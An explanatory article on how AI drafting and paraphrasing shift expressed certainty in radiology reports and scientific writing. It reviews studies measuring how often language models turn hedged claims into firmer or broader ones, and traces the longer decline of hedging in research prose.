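# How AI drafting affects expressed uncertainty and professional judgement

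## What can be lost when an AI drafts what a professional signs?

AI drafting means using a large language model (LLM), a program that generates text, to write, complete, reword or summarise something that a person then sends or signs. Doctors use it for clinical notes, and scientists use it for papers and peer reviews. Whoever signs the text is responsible for it, including how certain it sounds. Researchers study whether the drafts change a writer's doubts, observations and decisions as well as the wording.

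Writing with AI help is now common in at least one profession, biomedical research. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) estimated from word frequencies that 89% of open-access biomedical papers showed signs of help from a language model by the end of 2025. That figure includes papers in which a model fixed one paragraph as well as papers in which it wrote the whole text. In passages of equal length, help was about twice as common in Discussion sections (68%), where authors interpret their results, as in Methods sections (32%).

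An AI paraphrase can remove uncertainty that a professional expressed. In one example, a radiologist reading a chest X-ray noted increased empty space behind the breastbone and gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation among others. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, paraphrase the passage. The paraphrase attributed the space to COPD outright, though nobody had taken a new X-ray or examined the patient again. Belem and colleagues warn that a clinician who relied on the paraphrase might move too early towards treating COPD.

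In this case, the paraphrase lost the hedge, the wording that marked COPD as a possibility, but kept the observation about the space behind the breastbone. A looser draft could have lost the observation too. If it had read only "changes consistent with COPD", which would fit thousands of X-rays, it would have omitted the one thing that only this radiologist, looking at this image, could report. A later reader who doubted the diagnosis would then have no finding to go back to.

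It is harder to tell whether a draft has replaced the radiologist's own judgement. Here the radiologist had weighed the candidates before the model produced anything, so putting "possibly" back would repair the report. If the model had written the first version and the radiologist had read it and agreed, there might be no doubt left to restore. The report would accurately record what the radiologist believed, but that belief would have come from the draft. Comparing two versions of a sentence can reveal a lost hedge, but to detect a replaced judgement, a researcher has to know what the same professional, or a similar one, would have concluded without the draft.

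### Hedges and boosters

A hedge is a word or phrase that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "low suspicion for". A booster, such as "clearly" or "definitely", raises it. The term "hedge" in this sense goes back at least to the linguist George Lakoff, who wrote in 1972 about words that make things "fuzzier or less fuzzy", according to *Hedging*, an overview of the concept from Viadrina, a German university. Lakoff was interested in categories, such as why it makes sense to call a penguin "sort of a bird" but would be absurd to say the same of a raven.

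Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, studied physicians in a large paediatric intensive-care unit and found a great deal of uncertainty about the technical medicine, as well as about its emotional and ethical sides. They distinguished two kinds of hedge. An approximator, such as "sort of" in "His feet were sort of blue", changes the colour the speaker is claiming. A shield, such as "I think" in "I think his feet were blue", leaves the colour unchanged but reduces the speaker's commitment to the claim. The "possibly" in the COPD report is a shield. Later linguists doubted that the distinction holds up well in real speech, but it is useful for drafting because deleting an approximator changes the reported finding, while deleting a shield changes how firmly the author stands behind it.

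The main reason not to cut shields as padding comes from the linguist Ken Hyland, who argues in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005) that scientists write "X may cause Y" instead of "X causes Y" to specify the actual state of knowledge. The two sentences make different claims and need different evidence. One X-ray can justify writing that a patient may have COPD, but a doctor would normally want a breathing test as well before writing that the patient has it.

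Researchers who turn reports into data also treat hedges as information. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) assigns probabilities to the hedging phrases in chest X-ray reports. It describes a second, implicit kind of uncertainty as well. Because radiologists record findings selectively, a reader cannot always tell whether an unmentioned problem was absent or not recorded.

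In 56 research articles from eight disciplines, Hyland counted 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, or about 85 per article. The rate was near 20 in marketing and philosophy and below 10 in physics. He also found that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same fields. Textbooks mostly present claims that specialists have already accepted, so they need fewer hedges. Claims therefore normally lose their hedges over time, but usually only after other researchers have been persuaded. If a model drops a hedge while rewording a claim, the claim reads like one in a textbook even though no more researchers have accepted it.

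Writers sometimes hedge for reasons other than doubt. Hyland describes authors who hedge to protect their reputations in case a claim proves wrong, and others who hedge out of respect for readers ("we suggest" leaves a colleague room to disagree). Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, cite earlier interviews in which clinicians noted that a phrase such as "low suspicion" may serve as medico-legal protection. Deleting such hedges could expose a doctor to legal risk or offend a colleague, even if the text still conveys the writer's confidence accurately.

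The same hedges serve all these purposes, often at once, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to find a single motive for a given example. A count of hedges is therefore a rough measure of doubt at best, and a model given only the sentence has little basis for deciding which hedges the author could do without.

### Certainty, truth and calibration

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Belem and colleagues give it a simple notation. They write c(x) for the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change in a rewrite as

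δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

δ is positive when the rewrite sounds more certain than its source (inflation) and negative when it sounds less certain (deflation). It does not depend on whether the patient has COPD.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements prove right. An MIT News article on radiologists' reports illustrates this with a weather app. The app is well calibrated if it rains on about 83% of the days when the forecast was an 83% chance of rain. Words are harder to check than percentages because a person who calls something "likely" may not have an exact number in mind. The researchers in the article therefore treat each phrase as covering a range of probabilities.

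Suppose a radiologist writes "possibly COPD" in 100 reports, and 40 of the patients turn out to have the disease. That seems a fair use of "possibly". If a model rewords all 100 reports to state that the patient has COPD, 60 of them become false, and the other 40, though true, overstate how sure the radiologist was.

Suppose instead that 95 of the 100 patients had COPD. The radiologist was too cautious, and the reworded reports would be closer to the facts than the originals. They would still be a poor record of the radiologist's opinion. The improvement would also be luck, because the model had only the radiologist's sentence to work from, not the X-ray. A hospital that wanted better-calibrated radiologists would do better to tell them what their past patients turned out to have.

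Belem and colleagues use the term epistemic faithfulness for preserving both what a source states and how certainly it states it. A rewrite can keep every fact but change the certainty. When one sentence was paraphrased repeatedly in their study, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (small collections of fluid around the lungs) became a statement that they "may be present" and then that they "are present". The fluid's location and size stayed the same, so a check that looked only for invented or missing findings would probably pass the last version. Most of the models they tested raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

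### Four kinds of drafting

How much a draft can lose depends on what the person put into it. In the COPD example, the radiologist supplied a finished text with the finding, the candidate diagnoses and the hedge, leaving the model only the phrasing. A lost hedge is easiest to prove in this kind of rewriting because anyone can compare the two versions.

Rewriting may also be researchers' main use of these tools, though the evidence is thin. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that, among authors who disclosed using an LLM, around 80% reported proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% reported generating text. The sample was small. Surveys give a different ratio, which suggests that authors disclose proofreading more readily than generating text.

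When an AI composes a draft from a prompt, the person supplies only an instruction and perhaps a few facts. "Write an impression for an X-ray with increased space behind the breastbone" contains an observation but no diagnosis, so the model has to come up with the possible diagnoses and decide how confident to sound about each. Because the prompt contains no hedges, any "possibly" in the draft is the model's, and comparing the draft with the prompt won't reveal a missing one. The radiologist may not start weighing the possible diagnoses until the draft is already on the screen.

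With autocomplete, a person types the opening words and accepts or ignores the model's suggestion for what comes next. For example, a radiologist might type "the increased space could reflect", which already contains the hedge, and the model would suggest a disease. The effects of autocomplete seem to depend on the length of the suggestion. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) describes an experiment by Dhillon and colleagues (2024) in which sentence-length suggestions did not improve the quality of people's writing. Paragraph-length suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but writers felt less ownership of the text and less satisfaction with it. Findings about one form of drafting may therefore not apply to another, even when both are called autocomplete.

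When an AI summarises, the person supplies far more than the draft can hold. The main professional example is the ambient AI scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. Much of what the doctor says is in everyday language for the patient's benefit, and Zhou and colleagues point out that standard clinical hedging may be less consistent in such conversations. A doctor can also suspect something without saying it aloud. In an illustration from Zhou and colleagues, a draft reads "the patient has viral infection" and the clinician changes "has" to "likely has". The recording may never have included "likely", in which case the model did not delete it, but the note still needed it.

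Summarizing also involves choosing what to include, and clinicians often disagree with the AI's choices. Across 62,811 sections of notes from University of California clinics, Zhou and colleagues found that clinicians dropped 216,199 drafted sentences, more than three per section, and added 165,939 new ones. These totals overstate how much content clinicians removed and added, because the matching method counts a heavily reworded sentence as both dropped and new.

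When an AI drafts from a document, it may leave out doubts expressed by someone other than the signer. A scientist who signs a literature review that a model summarised from other people's abstracts is also vouching that the review reports their hedges accurately.

### Why one text cannot show homogenisation

Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of style, content or judgement across texts by different people. For example, fifty radiologists might each describe a similar X-ray. Most put COPD first, but a few raise an explanation the others missed. If one model rewords all fifty reports and keeps only the most common explanation, a colleague who checks any single report might find nothing to object to. Only someone who compared all fifty reports before and after the rewording would see that the rarer explanations were gone.

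Holzwarth and colleagues found the word "these" in 50% of the biomedical abstracts in their collection from December 2025. The trend from 2018 to 2022, before language models were widely used, predicted 33%. The extra 17% came from the 67% of abstracts that were expected to lack the word. Dividing 17 by 67 gives a minimum estimate of about 25% for the share of abstracts that a model had helped to write or edit. But finding "these" in one particular abstract is almost no evidence that a model was used, because a third of abstracts would have contained the word anyway.

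The same data show that writers' vocabulary is converging. Before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers contained far fewer of the words that models use unusually often than papers from countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States. By 2025 the frequencies were close. This will have helped many writers, since a model can remove a language barrier unrelated to the quality of their science. However, two papers with the same vocabulary can still report different observations and reach opposite conclusions.

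## Do language models make hedged claims sound more certain?

Most language models that researchers have tested raise the certainty a writer expresses more often than they lower it. The changes are usually small, and a few models do the opposite on some kinds of text. The most direct evidence comes from Belem and colleagues, who between March and May 2026 had ten models reword sentences from research papers and chest X-ray reports.

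### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues define certainty distortion (CD) as the share of source and rewrite pairs in which δ, the rewrite's certainty minus the source's, is not zero:

CD = (pairs with δ ≠ 0) ÷ (all pairs).

If a model rewords 100 sentences and makes 20 sound more certain and 10 less certain, its CD is 30%, with 20 points of inflation and 10 of deflation. CD measures how often certainty changes, not by how much, so a change from "may" to "probably" counts the same as a change from "may" to "is".

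Belem and colleagues tried to find δ by scoring each text separately and subtracting. They used classifiers, programs trained on people's ratings of certainty. The scores fell when a claim became weaker but barely moved when it became stronger. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" that the liver was important in a disease, and 0.999 to a version in which the findings "strongly support" the same idea.

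They therefore had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly. The model received them as Text A and Text B, with nothing to show which was the original. It wrote out its reasoning about the wording and then chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". Because language models can favour a text because of its position, the researchers repeated every comparison with the order swapped. They kept the weaker answer if the two agreed on direction but not on strength, and recorded no change if the two contradicted each other. Contradictions occurred in 7% to 18% of the scientific pairs, depending on the model and the task.

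Belem and colleagues tested this judge's accuracy on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately altered. It correctly identified 99 of 100 weakened sentences and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. In 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it reported an increase in nine and a decrease in four. The resulting 13% error rate is rough, because the test used an earlier prompt with only three possible answers and some of the "equal" pairs may really have differed a little. It still suggests that a measured distortion of 12% or 13% could be mostly noise, and that the judge itself may add slightly to the apparent tendency towards inflated certainty.

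Belem and colleagues also compared the judge with people. They had 129 American adults with university degrees each judge 20 pairs from a pool of 240, giving about ten opinions per pair. The annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

Annotators disagreed so much that no single pair has a firm right answer, so the researchers used the average opinion as their standard. A typical annotator's answers correlated at 0.34 with the average of everyone else's, while those of the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, correlated at 0.47. The judge therefore predicts how readers in general will take a sentence better than one randomly chosen reader does, but still only moderately well. All 240 pairs were scientific, and nobody ran the same check on the radiology sentences, where phrases such as "cannot exclude" have conventional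 meanings that a general-purpose model might misjudge.

### How often certainty changed

The scientific material was 397 one-sentence findings from papers in fields such as biology and psychology. Each model paraphrased every finding and, separately, rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist might. The medical material was 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. The models paraphrased these too, and also simplified them for patients.

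Five models did all four tasks. The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news rewrite | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
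| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, paraphrased the 800 radiology sentences, it changed the certainty of 29.1% of them (about 233). It made 19.9% (159) more certain, about twice as many as the roughly 9% (74) it made less certain. The judge recorded no change in the other 567.

These rates would probably be lower for a whole report. Belem and colleagues chose uncertain sentences for half of their sample of 800, while most sentences in a findings section are plain descriptions such as "The right lung is clear."

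News rewriting changed certainty most. One paper said that its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make an amputation wound regenerate. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed "provide evidence" to "Scientists have discovered", and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B produced nearly the same opening. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". Its rewrites typically kept such wording, which helps explain its lower score.

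Even plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, a larger share than for the radiology sentences. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since the one for scientific paraphrases included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the source and the one for single radiology sentences did not. A model that can't reuse "suggests" has to choose another verb, and few verbs express exactly the same degree of certainty.

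Writers often ask a model to do more than paraphrase. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) examined what models do when asked to improve an argument. The models shortened the texts, merged sentences and made the arguments more persuasive overall. The paper did not report certainty as such, but hedges are easy to lose when a text has to become shorter and more persuasive.

#### Which way the changes went

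On the scientific tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology tasks, four of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The ratio was highest for GPT-5.4 nano, at three increases for every decrease.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, showed the opposite pattern on radiology reports, lowering certainty in 19.9% of its rewrites and raising it in about 12%. Lowering certainty also distorts a report, and a clear finding that reads as doubtful could send a patient for tests they don't need.

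The Llama result, however, depends on the judge. Belem and colleagues scored the same rewrites again with one of the older classifiers, which detected fewer changes, in between 6% and 13% of radiology paraphrases for the five models. It rated 11.8% of Llama 3.3's paraphrases as more certain than the originals and only 1.2% as less certain. The classifier was trained on scientific findings, so it may read X-ray reports badly, but the GPT-5.4 mini judge has not been checked by humans on such reports either. With both methods, the other four models inflated certainty in radiology paraphrases more than they deflated it.

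Most of the changes were slight. Distortion in news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6% if only the judge's "clearly" answers count. Four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them. The lower range is more relevant to someone worried about losses as large as "may" becoming "is", because the higher range includes rewrites that many readers would not tell apart from the original.

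### Hedged sentences have more room to rise

A model would appear to inflate certainty somewhat even if it changed certainty at random. A sentence such as "This could potentially be projectional" (meaning that the shadow may come only from the angle of the X-ray) can hardly become less certain, while "The right lung is clear" can hardly become more certain. Random changes to a collection with many hedged sentences would therefore mostly increase certainty.

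Belem and colleagues tested for this by ranking the source sentences by certainty. GPT-5.4 mini compared the sentences with one another, and a Bradley–Terry statistical model turned the wins, losses and ties into a score for each sentence, much like a chess rating. The researchers then took the least certain and most certain quarters. Because these groups are the same size, a language model with no bias towards more or less certainty should raise the certainty of about as many sentences in the bottom group as it lowers in the top group.

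Most of the models didn't behave that way. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. On radiology, models typically raised 25% to 30% of the least certain sentences and lowered under 16% of the most certain ones. Llama 3.3 was again the exception, since it lowered certain sentences at least as often as it raised uncertain ones.

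Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about 20% of the scientific findings in the most certain group, which had few hedges. For example, one paper used "We show" to introduce the finding that a single meal had a lasting effect, and Gemini wrote that the analysis "proves" it. Protecting the hedges in a text would not prevent a change like that.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

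A text may pass through a model more than once. A radiologist might use one to reword a sentence, a colleague to summarise the report for a referral, and the clinic to simplify the referral for the patient. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output over five rounds. They compared every version with the original sentence, so the figures show the cumulative change.

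Nearly all the change in scientific findings came in the first round, but inflation in radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five. Across the models, the share of inflated sentences grew by 13 to 20 percentage points. Deflation stayed almost flat, at under 15% for every model except Llama 3.3.

The wording often became more certain in small steps. In one report, a cloudy area "could represent an early pneumonia". In a later version, "infiltrates are suggested by" the area, and in a version after that, "infiltration is evidenced by" it. Someone who compared only consecutive versions might accept each change.

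Once a radiology sentence had become more certain than its source, later rounds rarely reversed the change. Sentences that had become less certain were more likely to change direction and become more certain than their source. The radiology sentences also started with more hedges and similar markers that could be lost, at 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. Belem and colleagues offer that difference as a possible reason for the continued growth, but don't claim to have shown it.

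In real use, a text would pass through different models and people, and a careful reader might restore a hedge. Belem and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested human writers in the same chain, so it is unclear whether people would show the same drift.

### Larger and newer models

The first five models were mostly small and cheap. Belem and colleagues also tested larger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on news rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. They published the total rate of change and the rate of increases, and subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of decreases. The table shows the increases and decreases in per cent.

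| Model | News: more certain | News: less certain | Radiology: more certain | Radiology: less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1 | 24.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1 | 26.7 | 11.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 26.7 | 14.8 | 9.5 |
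| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4, the largest OpenAI model in the test, made news rewrites less certain than the source twice as often as it made them more certain. GPT-5.4 mini also lowered certainty more often than it raised it, and the older classifier showed the same pattern, with 16.4% of rewrites less certain and 10.8% more certain. On radiology text, however, both models raised certainty far more often than they lowered it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern, raising certainty in news and lowering it in radiology.

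These results make it hard to call inflation a fixed trait of a given model. A hospital or newsroom that wants to know whether its model inflates or deflates certainty more often would have to test the model on its own kind of text. Inflation was more common than deflation in most but not all of the eight models in the table, six for news and seven for radiology.

Larger models changed certainty less often in some cases. Among the Claude models, total change in news rewriting fell from 74.8% for Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Opus 4.7, but in radiology the rates were close, at 29.1% and 27.4%. GPT-5.4 changed certainty more often than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on both tasks. Since GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge, its ratings might have been biased towards its own rewrites, but the older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

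The newest models in the experiment were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers have since released stronger ones, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them, and the trend among the models above is too uneven to predict their results. The prompts were also deliberately simple, like an everyday user's, but explicit instructions to preserve certainty solved only part of the problem.

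### From sentences to whole papers

Professionals usually give a model more than one sentence. Belem and colleagues therefore had the first five models paraphrase 500 research abstracts from 2020, before AI drafting was common, and summarise each in one sentence. The models also paraphrased and simplified the full findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. The judge had to match each claim in the source with its counterpart in the rewrite before comparing the two.

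In the research abstracts, the models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the matched claims. Increases outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1, a much higher ratio than in the single sentences. In the X-ray reports, the models changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of sentences, and the ratio of increases to decreases ranged from 0.9 to 4.6. A findings section in this collection has about six sentences, so at 4% per sentence, roughly one report in four would contain a change.

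The document results are weaker evidence than the sentence results because no independent annotators checked the judge's matching. The researchers tested the medical version on 160 pairs whose certainty they had altered, but they also used those pairs to improve the prompt. They did not run a similar test on the version for research abstracts.

#### Summaries that broaden a claim

A summary can also overstate a finding by applying it to more people than the researchers studied. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked for this in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

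Two researchers coded each text as generalised if its conclusions included a generic statement, the present tense or a recommendation. A generic statement describes a whole category without saying how many of its members the statement applies to ("parental warmth is protective"). The present tense counted because "the drug reduces pain" is a broader claim than "the drug reduced pain", which describes a particular trial. Another researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and agreed closely with the original coding.

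The odds of containing a generalised conclusion were about twice as high for the summaries as for the original abstracts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had such a conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise them, the number of summaries with one was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek and 41 for ChatGPT-4.5.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, and they recommend those models for summarising. The raw counts are less reassuring for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the number of generalised conclusions doubled from 20 in the originals to 40 in the summaries, although the difference was not statistically significant. For Claude 2, an older model, the number was 19 in both.

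The summaries of the full articles could also be compared with human ones, because *NEJM Journal Watch*, which publishes short expert summaries of medical research, had covered all 100 articles. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The experts were specialists writing for other doctors, so the comparison is weak evidence of how language models compare with press officers or journalists.

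A summary can broaden a claim without making it sound more certain. One abstract reported that drinking coffee "did not result in" significantly more extra heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT wrote in its summary that the results "suggest" that coffee "does not" cause them. The summary added a hedge, so it would seem more cautious if we only counted hedges. But it also turned a result about the people in one trial into a statement about coffee in general.

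Llama 3.3 70B shows the same separation on a larger scale. It broadened more conclusions than any other model Peters and Chin-Yee tested, but it raised and lowered certainty about equally often in the single scientific sentences Belem and colleagues used. A check for lost hedges would therefore miss many of the changes it makes to a paper's claims.

Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its choice of words less random, may reduce overgeneralisation but increase certainty distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, the least random setting, than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for important work. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word increased certainty distortion by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The studies used different models and tasks, so their findings may not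 conflict, but lowering the temperature is not a safe way to fix both problems.

### How human writers compare

People exaggerate research findings too. Belem and colleagues had their judge assess the published news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings. The level of certainty differed from the paper's in 23.9% of them, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the news rewrites by the first five models.

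This was not a controlled comparison. The human writers had their own purposes and editors, and may have known more about each study than the one sentence the models received. The selection of sentences probably also favoured the humans. The pairs came from SPICED, a collection in which people rated how closely each news sentence matched the paper, and Belem and colleagues kept only pairs with high ratings. This filter would often have removed news sentences that badly distorted a finding, but it did not apply to the models' rewrites.

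Another method gives a higher human rate for sentences from the same collection. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, had people with degrees in the relevant fields rate the certainty of 800 findings and of the news reports or tweets about them. The ratings differed in 60% of the pairs, and 33% of the news reports were rated more certain than the paper. The raters scored each text separately on a four-point scale and agreed only moderately, so two equally certain texts would sometimes have received different scores by chance. The true human rate could be well below 60% and still be above 23.9%.

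Wührl and colleagues also found mostly small changes, typically from "somewhat certain" to "certain". Larger changes were about equally common in both directions. When they merged the four grades into two, certain and uncertain, 15% of certain findings had become uncertain in the reports, and 13% of uncertain findings had become certain.

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, found that journalists on average make findings sound less certain. They compared 6,586 findings in news stories with the same findings in the papers' abstracts, scoring both with a program they had trained on human ratings. Journalists often replaced exact numbers with words such as "roughly", which may account for part of the drop in certainty. However, Belem and colleagues found that related classifiers from the same project responded to weakened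 claims but largely missed strengthened ones. If the scoring program had the same flaw, it would make journalists look more cautious than they are.

Pei and Jurgens also found that the number of hedges in a sentence correlated only moderately (0.55) with people's judgements of how certain it sounded. A writer who says "further research is necessary" to establish a cause plainly expresses doubt, but uses no hedge from the usual lists. Comparing whole sentences, as Belem and colleagues did, is therefore a better test of a rewrite than counting the hedges before and after.

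#### Press releases

Much of the exaggeration in health news is already present in the press releases that journalists receive. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them. It ranked causal claims on a scale from "associated with" through "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". Among releases about correlational research, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. In addition, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper, and 36% of those about animal or cell studies drew stronger conclusions about humans.

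News stories usually matched the press release. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study on releases from 2014 and 2015 and found similar rates, 82% and 16%. They did not find the earlier link between exaggerated advice in releases and in news, perhaps because advice added by a press officer, such as a reminder to eat chocolate in moderation, can go beyond the paper without misleading anyone.

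These rates are not directly comparable with CD, because the British researchers measured causal strength, advice and relevance to humans, which only partly overlap with certainty. The rates still show that overstatement in 20% or 30% of cases would be nothing new in science communication. The rate also depends on who is writing. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues found overstated causal claims in 21% of press releases from major journals, compared with 33% of those from universities.

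The 2016 study also found that only about 15% of press releases contained a caveat, such as a warning that a study cannot prove cause and effect. When a release did, the odds that the news would carry a caveat were nearly ten times higher, and there was no sign that the release attracted less coverage. So journalists often repeat a caveat from the release but seldom add one that is missing. If a model drops a hedge while drafting a release and the press officer overlooks the change, journalists are unlikely to restore it.

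## Is doubt disappearing from published research?

Hedges have become rarer in machine-learning abstracts since ChatGPT appeared, and in engineering abstracts they are now rarer than expected from their earlier trend. But hedging in research articles had already been declining for decades, and medical preprints don't show the same downturn.

### Machine-learning abstracts

Jang, Lee and Choi (2026), in *SciZoom*, collected 44,946 papers dated 2020 to 2025 from four leading conferences on machine learning and language processing (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and EMNLP). Of these, 16,754 were classed as before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 28,192 as after it. They counted ten hedges: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". The rate fell from 1.88 per 1,000 words in the earlier papers to 1.45 in the later ones, a drop of 22.8%.

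Both rates are low. The average abstract had 177 words, so the rate fell from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. Hyland's figure of 14.6 per 1,000 words was based on whole articles and a much broader definition of a hedge.

Jang and colleagues also counted seven "assertive" words, such as "demonstrate", "outperform" and "prove". The frequency of these words barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25 per 1,000 words. They argue that if the field's norms had simply become bolder, these words would have increased as hedges declined, and that the pattern instead fits AI models removing caution from authors' text. The argument is not very strong, because researchers could come to dislike "may" without using "outperform" more often.

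Jang and colleagues state their findings more confidently in the introduction than later in the paper. In the introduction, they call the results the first large-scale evidence that writing with a language model "produces more confident yet homogenized scientific prose". Later, they say only that the results are "consistent with" models removing cautious wording, and they limit the claim to machine learning and language processing. They also acknowledge that researchers adopted the tools gradually, not all at once in November 2022, and that their own analysis did not adjust for changes in topic or paper length.

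### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Part of the drop in hedging that Jang and colleagues found, 0.43 per 1,000 words, could reflect a trend unrelated to AI. The average paper in the later group appeared about two and a half years after the average paper in the earlier one. If hedging had been falling by 0.1 per 1,000 words every year for other reasons, the comparison would show a drop of 0.25 without any effect from AI, which is more than half of the drop they found.

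The mix of conferences also changed. All the ICML and EMNLP papers are in the later group, so if authors at those conferences had always hedged less, adding their papers would have lowered the overall rate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because hedging also fell within NeurIPS (by 31.1%) and ICLR (by 20.7%). Abstract length can't explain the drop, since abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods.

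A shift in topics is harder to rule out as an explanation for fewer hedges. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) sorted language-processing papers from before and after ChatGPT by subject. After they adjusted for the number of papers in each period, 95% of the papers on training models with rewards and preferences came from the later period. A paper that reports a new method's benchmark scores may need fewer hedges than one about what a network has learned about grammar.

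The authors also changed. The number of NeurIPS papers in the collection nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from 2,751 to 5,286, and newcomers may have had different habits. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which hedging differed by field and by language. In applied linguistics, articles in German contained more hedges than those in Chinese. Authors who don't use a model themselves may also imitate the confident abstracts they read.

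A rough calculation suggests that models' direct edits may not account for the whole drop. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified 22.5% of computer-science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later group, deleting every hedge from the modified abstracts would have produced a fall of 22.5%. Use was probably higher among machine-learning researchers and in 2025, and light edits can remove hedges too, so models could still account for much of the decline.

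### The decline before ChatGPT

Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, counted about 50 hedging terms in the full texts of more than 2,600 research articles published in *Science* from 1997 to 2021. Hedging fell significantly over that period, which ended before ChatGPT was released. A report by the journal's news team, quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*, puts the drop at about 40%, from 115.8 to 67.42 hedges per 10,000 words.

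Yao and colleagues suggest that authors were promoting their research by sounding more certain. Hedges declined as the language of academic papers became more positive. This correlation fits the explanation but does not establish it, since many other things about scientific publishing changed over those 25 years.

Medical writing may have changed in a similar way over a longer period. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, hedges made up almost one in 100 words in health and medical abstracts from the 1950s, and the rate has since nearly halved.

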